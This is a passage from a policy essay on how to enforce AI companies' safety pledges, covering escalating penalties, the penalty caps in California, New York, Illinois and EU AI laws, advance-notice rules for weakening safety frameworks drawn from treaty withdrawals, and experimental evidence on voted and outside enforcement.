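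Finally, enforcers may refuse to impose a large first penalty, or the law may forbid it. A fine of 250 that a regulator imposes in only half of the cases it establishes deters no more than a fine of 125 imposed in all of them. Müller and Schmitz's *Overdeterrence of Repeat Offenders When Penalties for First-Time Offenders are Restricted* finds that when the law limits the first penalty, lawmakers should typically set later penalties higher than they otherwise would, so that the prospect of them helps deter the first offence. This is a good reason for a steep schedule, but only if offenders expect to be in the same position again.

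### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed the best-known schedule of rising penalties for companies in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their enforcement pyramid rises from persuasion through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspension and then loss of the company's licence. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate and comes back down when it complies. The pyramid narrows towards the top because most cases should end early, because companies know that harsher penalties come next.

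The pyramid can work even if its first step does not outweigh the gain from breach. It assumes that many companies want to comply and that treating them as criminals would make them less willing. The rest have reason to take the milder steps seriously because the regulator can threaten to close them down. The logic is much the same as in the villages that could banish an offender.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black criticised the approach in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). Raising penalties one step at a time may be wrong when the risk is catastrophic, and a regulator may not deal with a company often enough for either to learn from the other's behaviour. A company's response may also depend more on competition or its own culture than on what the regulator does.

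Slow escalation is a particular problem in AI. If each step took six months, a regulator that began with persuasion would need two years to reach a suspension. OpenAI put out three major releases between June and September 2026 alone. A pyramid for AI developers would therefore need rules that let the regulator skip steps. It would also need a penalty at the top that is more severe than a modest fine, because the threat of that penalty is supposed to make the milder early steps work.

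### Evidence on certainty, small fines and records

Hawaii's HOPE programme tested whether certain but mild punishment works. A judge in Honolulu clearly warned people on probation, who then had frequent random drug tests. A failed test or missed appointment led quickly to jail, usually for a few days. In *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009), Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported on a trial that randomly assigned 493 people to HOPE or ordinary probation. Over the following year, 21% of the HOPE group were arrested for a new crime, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group also failed fewer of their drug tests (13%, compared with 46%).

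Trials elsewhere did not reproduce this result. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied more than 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas and found no significant overall reduction in arrests. A similar programme in Delaware also failed to reduce reoffending. Supporters of HOPE blame differences in how the sites ran it, while sceptics think much of the Hawaiian result came from an unusually committed judge or an unusually weak comparison programme. Either way, a small penalty does not reliably change behaviour, even when it is certain.

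These results apply only loosely to companies. A company can weigh risks more calmly than the probationers, many of whom were addicted to drugs, but it can also decide that a small fine is worth paying even when it is certain. HOPE also made both detection and punishment more certain, so the trials don't show how much each contributed.

A small fine can make behaviour worse. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. After the first four weeks, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for picking up a child more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled at those centres and stayed at that level after the fine ended.

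Parents may have felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had not known how the centre would respond to lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was mild. The second explanation is a serious concern for a schedule that starts low, because an AI company that worries vaguely about what a government might do could be relieved to see a published fine of $1 million. Including a severe later step in the published schedule would avoid this problem, provided the company believed the penalties would reach that step.

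The study is small, and parents who know their child's teachers differ from companies with legal departments. *Does Monetary Punishment Crowd Out Pro-Social Motivation?* (2010), by Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues, examines a case closer to that of a company. Norwegian local authorities faced fines when patients stayed in hospital waiting for a place in long-term care, and patients stayed longer when the fines applied. Neither study suggests that large fines backfire, and the usual interpretation is that a fine must be large enough to make up for the goodwill it drives out.

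The best evidence for escalation among companies comes from air pollution in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fines repeat offenders more and can label them high-priority violators, which brings closer scrutiny. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) used data on plants and enforcement to model how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment. It estimated that if the EPA treated every violation alike, pollution damage would rise by 164% with total fines unchanged, and that preventing this rise would require 519% more in fines.

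These effects are large, and they concern firms that weigh costs much as an AI developer would. But they come from simulations of a policy that the EPA has not tried, so they depend on the model being right. A plant can respond to its first violation by buying equipment that prevents more, and it usually keeps operating under the same regulator for years. Each violation does limited damage. The study therefore supports escalation more for routine, repeated breaches than for a single dangerous release.

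Laboratory evidence for escalating penalties is weaker. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved participants between two groups with different chances of inspection and different fines, according to their record. Participants responded less sharply than the theory predicted, which Cason and Gangadharan attribute to limits on how well people calculate. In the experiment on shared resources described in the previous section, graduated sanctions worked better, but only in the long term.

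### What the law now charges AI developers

The penalties that legislators in several places have set for AI developers are the closest thing to a real schedule. The three American state laws below all penalise a large developer for failing to follow the safety framework it wrote itself.

| Law | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
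| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0538 | $1 million | $3 million |
| EU, AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

California caps the penalty for each violation, and the amount depends on the violation's severity, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). The section does not raise the cap for repeat offenders. Lawmakers had considered a maximum of $10 million before cutting it to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

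New York adopted escalating penalties, but much smaller ones than it first planned. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in earlier versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that Governor Kathy Hochul preferred a flat $1 million, which would have removed the escalation.

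The limits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* match New York's and also cover a failure to get an independent audit. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The state can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The charge grows with the length of a breach rather than the number of earlier breaches, and a company that went a year without a statement would owe only $365,000, in addition to any other penalty.

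Neither state's penalty section clears a company's record after a period of good behaviour or restarts the count with each model, so both avoid a weakness of many penalty schedules. But neither explains how to count several breaches that come to light together. A company that omitted the same document for three models before any court ruled could argue that all three were first violations. The maximum penalty would then be $3 million, instead of $7 million for one first violation and two later ones.

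The EU caps penalties in proportion to the company's size. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made in codes of practice. The article does not raise the maximum after an earlier breach. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

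Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. At that rate, it takes in enough to pay a $1 million penalty about every eight minutes, and New York's $3 million penalty about every 23. The EU's penalty of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days' revenue for any company, or about $2 billion for one that takes in $17 billion every quarter.

Suppose such a company could release a model three weeks early by cutting its safety tests short, and that the new model would raise its revenue by 10% during those weeks. Ignoring costs, the early release would be worth about $390 million. No single state fine could deter that, even if the company were certain to pay it. At $1 million per violation, it would take about 390 violations to match the gain. The EU's maximum fine would be enough if the company thought it had at least a 19% chance of paying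 it in full. That condition is hard to meet because the Commission would have to discover the breach, show that the company acted deliberately or negligently, and choose to impose the maximum fine.

The state fines could still work for small duties. Publishing a report costs a company little, so a $1 million fine with even modest publicity may outweigh what the company gains by not publishing. For larger promises, the problem in New York and Illinois is that the maximum fine is too low, not that fines rise too slowly. Tripling the fine does little when both the first and second fines are thousands of times smaller than the company's yearly revenue.

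California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. Those penalties might not have stopped the early release above, but they would have covered far more cases than the laws that passed.

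### Penalties other than fines

Unlike a fine, a delayed release costs a company more when the model is worth more. If a company saves three weeks by skipping tests and has a 50% chance of getting caught, then under the condition *F* ≥ *G*/*p* its next release must be delayed by at least six weeks, assuming that a week is worth the same both times. Nobody has to estimate the company's profits to calculate this. The delay also gives testers time to examine the next model, whereas a fine leaves the risk unchanged. The main drawback is that a delay also harms customers, including those who might use the model to find security flaws or treat disease.

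Polinsky and Shavell treat the loss of a right to operate as a different way of reducing harm, since a company that cannot act does not need to be deterred. The EU has a version of this power. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market. Illinois's ban on operating without a disclosure statement is similar, but a company can lift it by filing the statement.

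Loss of government contracts falls between a fine and a ban in severity. A public agency could suspend new contracts after one established breach and cancel existing ones after a second. This would hurt a company that sells a lot to governments but have little effect on one that sells mainly to consumers. Governments that depend on a company's models may also hesitate to carry out the threat.

### When escalation fails

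Escalation is a poor choice when one breach can do irreversible harm. In the example of 20, 80 and 320, the firm commits four breaches before the schedule stops it. If each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the schedule would allow a risk of about 4%, while a flat fine above 200 would allow none. Penalties for such breaches should start at the top of the schedule.

Escalation also fails when few rounds remain. With only three occasions to breach, the firm in the example has a one-in-four chance of ever facing the 320 fine. This matters little for publication duties, which come up every few months, but a company may expect to face only one or two more decisions about whether to pause training a dangerous model.

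Slow enforcement also uses up rounds. California sued OpenAI nine months after the disputed release in February 2026, and the company kept releasing models in the meantime. A second penalty cannot influence those releases if nobody has imposed the first. Provisional findings within a few weeks, with an appeal later, would make a rising penalty schedule much more useful.

The third danger is a record that restarts with each new model. Companies rename and replace their models so often that a count of breaches tied to one model would almost never get past the first step. The record should belong to the company and follow the business if it merges or moves its models to a subsidiary. It could still expire after several years of compliance, because a company that has changed its leaders and practices may deserve another chance. That period would have to be long compared with the time between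 releases, or the company could wait it out and then commit another breach.

A low first penalty is still sensible for late reports, missing documents and other breaches that a company can correct, but the second should exceed what the company gains from the breach divided by the chance of getting caught.

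## What advance notice adds

Notice rules take effect earlier than penalties, which come after a breach, and some change a company's choice without any fine. One kind requires a company to announce that it will weaken or drop a pledge some time before it does so. Another requires an enforcer to warn a company before penalizing it. A third requires an inspector to say when an inspection will take place. These rules affect different parts of the condition for keeping a pledge, *G* ≤ min[*p*(*F* + *R*), *X*], and notice of an inspection can weaken the pledge.

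### Effects on a company's choice

Notice of exit makes leaving less attractive. The cheap-exit company in the first section would gain $200 million by cutting its safety testing short, and would lose only $50 million by leaving its pledge openly. Suppose the gain comes from reaching the market ten weeks early, at $20 million a week. If the company has to wait *n* weeks between announcing its exit and acting on it, leaving is worth, in millions of dollars,

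200 − 20*n* − 50

This falls to zero at 7.5 weeks, so a company facing eight weeks' notice keeps its pledge, which a larger fine could not achieve.

The wait may also raise the exit cost, *X*, by giving customers, employees and legislators time to react. If their reaction costs the company another $30 million, six weeks' notice is enough. But notice has much less effect when the gain is lasting. If a company can expect the same $200 million whenever it leaves, and values money a year from now at 90% of money today, waiting 90 days costs it only about $5 million.

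A company can also ignore the rule by announcing a change and acting on it the same day. Everyone would notice, so *p* would be close to 100%, but the company would face a penalty of *F* + *R*, and *F* is zero for most pledges. A notice rule therefore needs its own penalty, or at least an audience whose opinion matters to the company.

A warning before a penalty mainly protects honest companies. In the previous section, a 5% chance of a wrongful finding raised the necessary fine from 200 to about 222. If companies could clear up all of these mistakes after a warning, 200 would be enough again. But a company could also break a rule on purpose, wait for the warning, then stop and pay nothing. It would keep whatever it gained in the meantime, which is little for a late report but may be nearly all of the breach's benefit for an early release.

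Advance notice of an inspection changes *p*, the chance of detection. If notice lets a company hide problems, so that *p* falls from 50% to 20%, the fine needed to deter a gain of 100 rises from 200 to 500. Notice matters less for problems that nobody can fix in a week, such as a company's failure to run safety tests months ago. It may raise *p* slightly if the right staff and records are waiting when the inspector arrives.

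### Notice periods in treaties

Treaties have the longest record of requiring notice before a party leaves. If a treaty implies a right to withdraw but has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires at least twelve months' notice. Many treaties set their own notice period.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires a state that wants to leave to give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and to explain which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that this requirement was meant to give the Council a chance to deal with a withdrawal that might threaten peace.

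North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993, a month after international inspectors demanded access to two plutonium storage sites. The treaty still bound it until mid-June, and the United States used the time to lead an international effort to persuade it to stay, according to *North Korea drops out*, an article from that spring. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The talks produced an agreement in 1994 under which it would halt and eventually dismantle its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The notice period gave diplomats time to respond and gave North Korea something to bargain with.

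Ten years later the same clause achieved almost nothing. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) reports that most observers rejected this and counted a new three months, to 10 April. The Security Council met on 9 April, the last day, but it only expressed concern, because China and Russia opposed its involvement. By then North Korea had expelled the inspectors and restarted a reactor. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

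Three months' notice was long enough for a response in 1993. The main problem in 2003 was that the Security Council was divided and did not use the time it had. Boutherin, in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Withdrawal Clause*, therefore wants the Council to be able to act on any withdrawal that may conceal a violation. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, points out that both of North Korea's withdrawal announcements followed accusations of cheating. To close the same gaps in AI pledges, a notice rule would need to cancel any notice that a company suspends and keep earlier breaches punishable after the company leaves.

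The Paris Agreement on climate change imposes a longer wait. A country cannot give notice in its first three years as a party, and its exit takes effect a year after the notice at the earliest. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not give formal notice until 4 November 2019. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Under President Biden, the United States rejoined 107 days later. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left in January 2026, with no presidential election in between.

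The notice period made the first US exit from the Paris Agreement easy to reverse, but it barely affected what the government did. Trump said in 2017 that the country would stop implementing the agreement that day, and the agreement's emissions targets were not legally binding. An AI company could likewise stop its safety tests during a notice period if the rule kept its name on a pledge without requiring the tests to continue.

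Research on exit clauses focuses more on why states want them than on how long the notice period should be. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945. Helfer argues that an exit clause works like insurance. States will accept deeper commitments if they know they can leave, but an exit that is too easy invites them to leave whenever compliance becomes burdensome. This fits the model, in which notice discourages leaving without ruling it out. However, states negotiate the notice period along with the rest of the treaty, so a count of withdrawals cannot isolate its effect.

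### Evidence on warnings before penalties

Warnings can change behaviour at very little cost. For *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (2013), Gerlinde Fellner, Rupert Sausgruber and Christian Traxler sent randomly varied letters to Austrian households suspected of not paying the television licence fee. The letters substantially raised compliance compared with a group that received none. A version stressing the high risk of detection raised it further, while appeals to morality added nothing.

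Threats can help even when nobody has to carry them out. *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments* (2013), by David Masclet, Charles Noussair and Marie-Claire Villeval, describes a laboratory game in which participants could threaten to punish others for contributing too little to a shared fund, and later chose whether to do it. The threats raised contributions. But when participants could also punish one another for the gap between a threat and the actual punishment, threats became milder, and contributions fell to or below the level seen without threats.

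Evidence on companies is less encouraging. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, 2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took the regulator more seriously. Sanctions that carried no fine had no detectable effect. The study was not an experiment, and the cases in which regulators use milder sanctions may differ from those in which they impose fines.

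None of these studies randomly assigned companies to receive either a warning before a fine or an immediate fine, the comparison needed for a penalty schedule for AI companies. The HOPE probation programme combined an opening warning hearing with quick jail terms, so its trials cannot separate the effects of the two either.

A warning with a short deadline is still a sensible first step for mistakes that a company can correct. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses in its first year under its own safety framework, including model evaluations finished three days late. A fine for that would have punished the company for being candid and done little for safety. But a warning could come too late if a company has already released a dangerous model.

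### Announced and unannounced inspections

*Unannounced Versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Lars Ehlers and colleagues, 2017) reports one of the few randomised comparisons of announced and unannounced inspections. The researchers assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to surprise visits and 11 to announced ones, and inspectors scored each hospital on 113 indicators. The researchers expected surprise visits to find more failures, but those visits found 0.6 percentage points fewer, a difference well within the range of chance. The data made it unlikely that surprise visits uncovered more than about 1.3 percentage points of extra failures.

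Air pollution gives a different result. Many American monitoring stations measure particles only one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the gap was larger in areas that risked breaking the legal limit, where being caught would have had worse consequences. The average effect is small, but it comes from areas responding to the schedule.

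American law forbids anyone to give coal mines advance notice of a federal inspection. At the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, guards radioed warnings underground when inspectors reached the gate. Federal investigators concluded that managers used the warnings to hide violations.

The differences probably come from how much a warned organisation can change before the inspection. A hospital can't retrain its staff in a few weeks, but a miner can hang a ventilation curtain in minutes. If so, an inspector could safely announce a visit to examine an AI company's past test results, provided that the company can't alter its records. Surprise matters more for checking access to model weights, or whether anyone is monitoring how employees use an unreleased model.

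Notice can improve compliance when it arrives before the conduct being inspected. In *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (2001), Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian told 1,724 randomly chosen Minnesota taxpayers that the state would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Low- and middle-income taxpayers reported more tax than a control group, but high-income taxpayers reported less. The researchers suggest that wealthy taxpayers and their advisers treat an audit as a negotiation and open with a low offer. AI companies have similar advisers, so they may respond more like the wealthy taxpayers.

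### Rules for changing an AI safety framework

The rules for AI companies require them to disclose a change but not to give notice before making it. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new text and a justification "within 30 days" (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). On a plain reading, a company could weaken a testing rule on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the new rule on 30 June. The company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of the release, and this might reveal the change earlier. Even then, nobody would have had a chance to object beforehand.

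Under the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), notice also comes after the update, but the deadline is shorter. Companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office the updated framework within five business days of confirming the update.

The companies' own policies promise little more. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date" and list what has changed. This rules out secret changes but allows zero days' notice, which is what Anthropic gave for its major revision in February 2026. Anthropic also publishes safety goals that it does not treat as firm commitments. It archives these goals after it has completed or "meaningfully modified" them, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap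 Updates*.

OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework "a living document" and has set no notice period for changing it. Before April 2025, the company had said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. The 15 April version allowed it to consider releasing "high"-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even "critical" ones if a rival had already released something similar. Fortune (2025) reported the change the next day, after it had taken effect.

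In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This gave outsiders some warning, but without a draft or a date they could not tell which rules would become weaker or when.

A company can change a commitment shortly before a decision that the change affects. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under this standard. Anthropic argued that the relatively few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be correct, but outsiders had about a week to question it before the release. With 90 days' notice,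 the old wording would have applied until 12 August.

### A 90-day rule in practice

Suppose a company's framework requires eight weeks of safety testing, and the company wants to cut this to three. Its next model will be ready for testing on 15 June. A weaker rule takes effect 90 days after the company announces it, and the company may then apply it to any testing still under way.

| | Announces the change when the model is almost ready | Announces the change well ahead |
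|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 1 June | 1 February |
| Three-week rule takes effect | 30 August | 2 May |
| Model ready for testing | 15 June | 15 June |
| Earliest permitted release | 10 August | 6 July |
| Time gained by weakening the rule | None | Five weeks |

In the June case, the company finishes the full eight weeks on 10 August, before the notice period ends and the shorter rule takes effect, so weakening the rule gains nothing for this model. Notice works best in cases like this, where the temptation arises too suddenly for the company to prepare. A company that plans ahead can get round the rule, as the February case shows, but legislators and customers then have five months to respond before the release.

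A company could also announce weaker rules routinely so that it always had one ready to use, much as North Korea tried to use its old notice. Applying a weaker rule only to models whose training begins after the notice period would prevent this in both cases, because developers usually start training months before a release.

The right notice period depends on how often companies release models. At OpenAI's pace in the summer of 2026, 90 days would usually cover the next release but not the one after. Ninety days would seem long by the standards of current policy. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary pre-release government reviews of up to 30 days for the most advanced models, and O'Brien (2026) notes in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome. But a pre-release review can delay any model it covers, while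 a notice rule burdens only companies that want to change their existing framework.

California could enforce such a rule without a new law if a company wrote it into its framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The framework would have to count deleting the notice rule as a weakening change, so that deletion also requires 90 days' notice. Otherwise the company could delete the rule and relax its tests on the same day. The state's low maximum fine would still limit the rule's force.

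Notice can also spread the problem it is meant to contain. A rival that learns in February that a competitor will relax its tests in May can announce the same change within days. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, raises a similar concern, that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Rivals can also copy a sudden change, but notice lets them do so before the first company has acted.

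The most serious objection to advance notice is that it would delay urgent safety improvements. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and a 90-day wait for each would have delayed useful changes, such as giving the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. Requiring notice only for changes that weaken a commitment would avoid this. Under that rule, OpenAI could have introduced its stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards in August without waiting.

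Some updates tighten some rules and loosen others. Anthropic's July version requires the company to disclose when it redacts its public risk reports, which is stricter than before. It also guarantees the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. A company can adopt the stricter parts of such an update immediately and delay the rest. When it is unclear which version of a rule is stricter, the company could follow both until the notice period ends.

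A weaker rule is occasionally safer, for example if a required disclosure would reveal a security flaw to attackers. An emergency exception could cover these cases, but someone outside the company should have to approve it, since a company in a hurry to release a model can describe almost any delay as an emergency.

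## Outside enforcement in experiments and in older industries

An outsider who approves emergency exceptions handles only part of enforcing a pledge. Enforcement requires detecting a possible breach, judging whether it broke the rule, and imposing the penalty. In the first section's model, detection and judgment determine *p*, while *F* depends on punishment.

A company that enforces its own commitments can fail at every stage. It chooses what to look for, and if it runs fewer tests, it will find fewer problems. It can settle an unclear rule in its own favour, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. It can then waive the penalty or pay it from one of its own accounts into another.

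The chance that a breach is penalized is the product of the chances that detection, judgment and punishment each work. A good inspector therefore does little to deter breaches if the company can overrule the findings. Suppose a breach would earn a company 100, and the penalty is 1,000. If each stage has a 50% chance of working, the expected penalty is 125, which is enough to deter the breach. Now suppose the company hires an inspector who catches 90% of breaches, but still judges its own case and finds against itself only one time in ten. With the chance of punishment still at 50%, the expected penalty is 45, which is less than the company would earn from the breach.

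Laboratory experiments mostly provide evidence about punishment, because the experimenter sees every breach and the rule is clear. The evidence on detecting and judging breaches comes from chemical plants, nuclear reactors and Indian factories.

### Penalties that people voted for

A penalty too small to deter anyone can still change behaviour if the people subject to it voted for it. Tyran and Feld (2006) tested this in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* with groups of three students. Each student had 20 points to keep or pay into a shared fund, and every point in the fund paid half a point to each member. Paying in all 20 points cost a student 10 but left the group better off. A severe fine of 14 points for paying in less than the full amount outweighed that cost, but a mild fine of 4 did not. The researchers imposed the fines on some students and let others decide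 by majority vote whether to have them.

Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, an earlier version of the study, report how much of their points the students contributed on average:

| | No fine | Mild fine | Severe fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers decided | 30% | 38% | 93% |
| Students voted | 22% after rejecting the mild fine, 15% after rejecting the severe one | 64% | 96% |

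The vote made little difference to the severe fine, which worked either way, but a large difference to the mild one, apparently because students took the result as a sign of what the others would do. They expected the others to contribute about 25% if neither had voted for the fine, and about 95% if both had. Once the mild fine passed, students who had voted against it contributed as much as its supporters, so the vote's effect did not come simply from cooperative people ending up in the same groups. But only half the students voted for the mild fine, and students can also infer something about the others' intentions from a failed vote.

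The fine in that experiment was automatic, but in *Institutional Endogeneity and Third-party Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (Marcin, Robalo and Tausch, 2016), a person decided whether to punish. At a laboratory in Bonn, three participants played a cooperation game for 20 rounds and then voted on whether a fourth, who had no stake in the game, should be able to punish anyone who failed to contribute. A computer counted the votes in some groups and ignored them in others, where it usually brought in the punisher anyway. Among groups that wanted a punisher, the researchers could then compare 23 that got one through their vote with 23 that got one by chance.

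The punishers could take up to 27 points from a player who gained 28 by not contributing, so even the maximum punishment left that player one point ahead. Punishers brought in by the vote used 14% of their maximum on average, while those brought in by chance used 40%. Each point of punishment was more effective at getting a player to contribute again when the group had chosen to have a punisher, and the punishers seem to have expected this.

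Groups with a chosen punisher cooperated and earned about as much over the 20 rounds as the other groups, even though their punishment was milder. They cooperated slightly more at first, but the other groups had overtaken them by the second half, as harsher punishment took effect. The finding that each punishment point worked better when the punisher was chosen is less certain than the finding that chosen punishers were milder, because the computer decided at random whether a vote counted, but the punishers decided for themselves how harsh to be.

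Companies that choose their own enforcer may therefore get a more lenient one. Leniency did no harm in Bonn, where the players needed only slight pressure, but it could do a lot if a company stands to gain hundreds of millions of dollars from a breach.

### Whether a group will accept an enforcer

These results concern groups in which the enforcer covers everyone. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied what happens when people can opt out of enforcement. Groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round, players first said whether they wanted to join an organisation that would make its members, but not outsiders, contribute all their points. The volunteers then learned how many others had volunteered, and the organisation was formed only if all the volunteers agreed.

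In one version, three players who bound themselves would earn about 23 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The fourth, who contributed nothing, would earn 44. When exactly three players volunteered, they went ahead only 23% of the time, although a player who cared only about money would accept the 23 points. When all four volunteered, they went ahead 69% of the time overall and 94% of the time in the last five rounds.

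The option of forming an organisation still doubled average contributions in this version, from 5.0 points to 10.6. In a second version, where contributions earned a higher return and groups cooperated fairly well without an organisation, it made no clear difference. Members of the organisation had to contribute and could not pay a fine instead, but Kosfeld and colleagues found much the same pattern in a further test with fines.

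Many players preferred having no enforcer to having one that exempted another player. A safety pledge with real penalties could fail for the same reason if one important competitor refused to sign, even if the other companies would still gain from it.

Groups also turn down enforcement that costs too much. In *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011) had groups of five in Copenhagen vote repeatedly on how to deal with members who contributed too little. Each vote offered two of three options. The formal system fined these members automatically, but everyone paid a fixed fee each round, much as an inspectorate costs money even when nobody breaks the rules. Under the informal system, members could pay to punish one another. The third option was no sanctions.

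When the fee was 10% of what the group could gain from full cooperation, more than 70% of groups at first chose a deterrent formal system over no sanctions. When the fee was 40%, fewer than 20% did, although the fines would have brought contributions close to the maximum. Their refusal was sensible enough, because groups without sanctions cooperated more than standard theory predicts, so an expensive system could add less.

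About 80% of groups also rejected informal sanctions the first time they voted on them. By the second such vote, after more experience with the game, between half and two-thirds accepted them. Most of the punishment fell on people who contributed little, but some fell on people who contributed a lot. Its victims were more likely to vote for formal sanctions when they had to choose between formal and informal ones.

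Experience with punishment does not always persuade people to choose it. Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Endogenous Choice of Institutional Punishment Mechanisms to Promote Social Cooperation*, gave participants ten rounds with peer punishment and ten without, then asked which system they wanted for a final round at ten times the stakes. No group had a majority for punishment when players never met the same partner twice, and only one group in nine did when they might meet again. Support was lowest where punishment had cost people the most.

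Botelho and colleagues also re-examined two well-known experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which peer punishment raised cooperation. Participants ended up 12% to 17% poorer with punishment than without it, because they spent so much punishing one another before cooperation improved. The Copenhagen groups stayed together for 28 rounds and had time to recover those costs, which probably explains much of the difference in how people voted.

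A vote can also help to keep a group together. *Endogenous Sanctioning Institutions and Migration Patterns* (Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia) describes an experiment in which participants could move between two groups, only one of which had formal sanctions at the start. When neither group could change its rules, most people ended up in the group with sanctions. When members could vote on the rules every five rounds, more of them stayed where they had started (83%, against 73% without a vote), and 62% were voting for sanctions by the end. Average contributions were about the same either way. Most people who left their group in this experiment moved towards enforcement, whereas the worry about a safety pledge is that companies will leave to escape enforcement.

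### Responsible Care before and after certification

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. Nash, who compared such codes across American industries, observes that they appear where the public thinks an industry is dangerous or lacks self-control.

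At first, only the companies themselves enforced the codes. Each one assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. The codes required members to work on reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

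King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, using the emissions that American plants must report to the government, weighted by toxicity. Members tended to be larger and better known, and they polluted more than others in the same line of business. Between 1990 and 1996 they improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its emissions by nearly half over the period studied, so a member could truthfully report large cuts under Responsible Care while improving more slowly than companies that had never joined.

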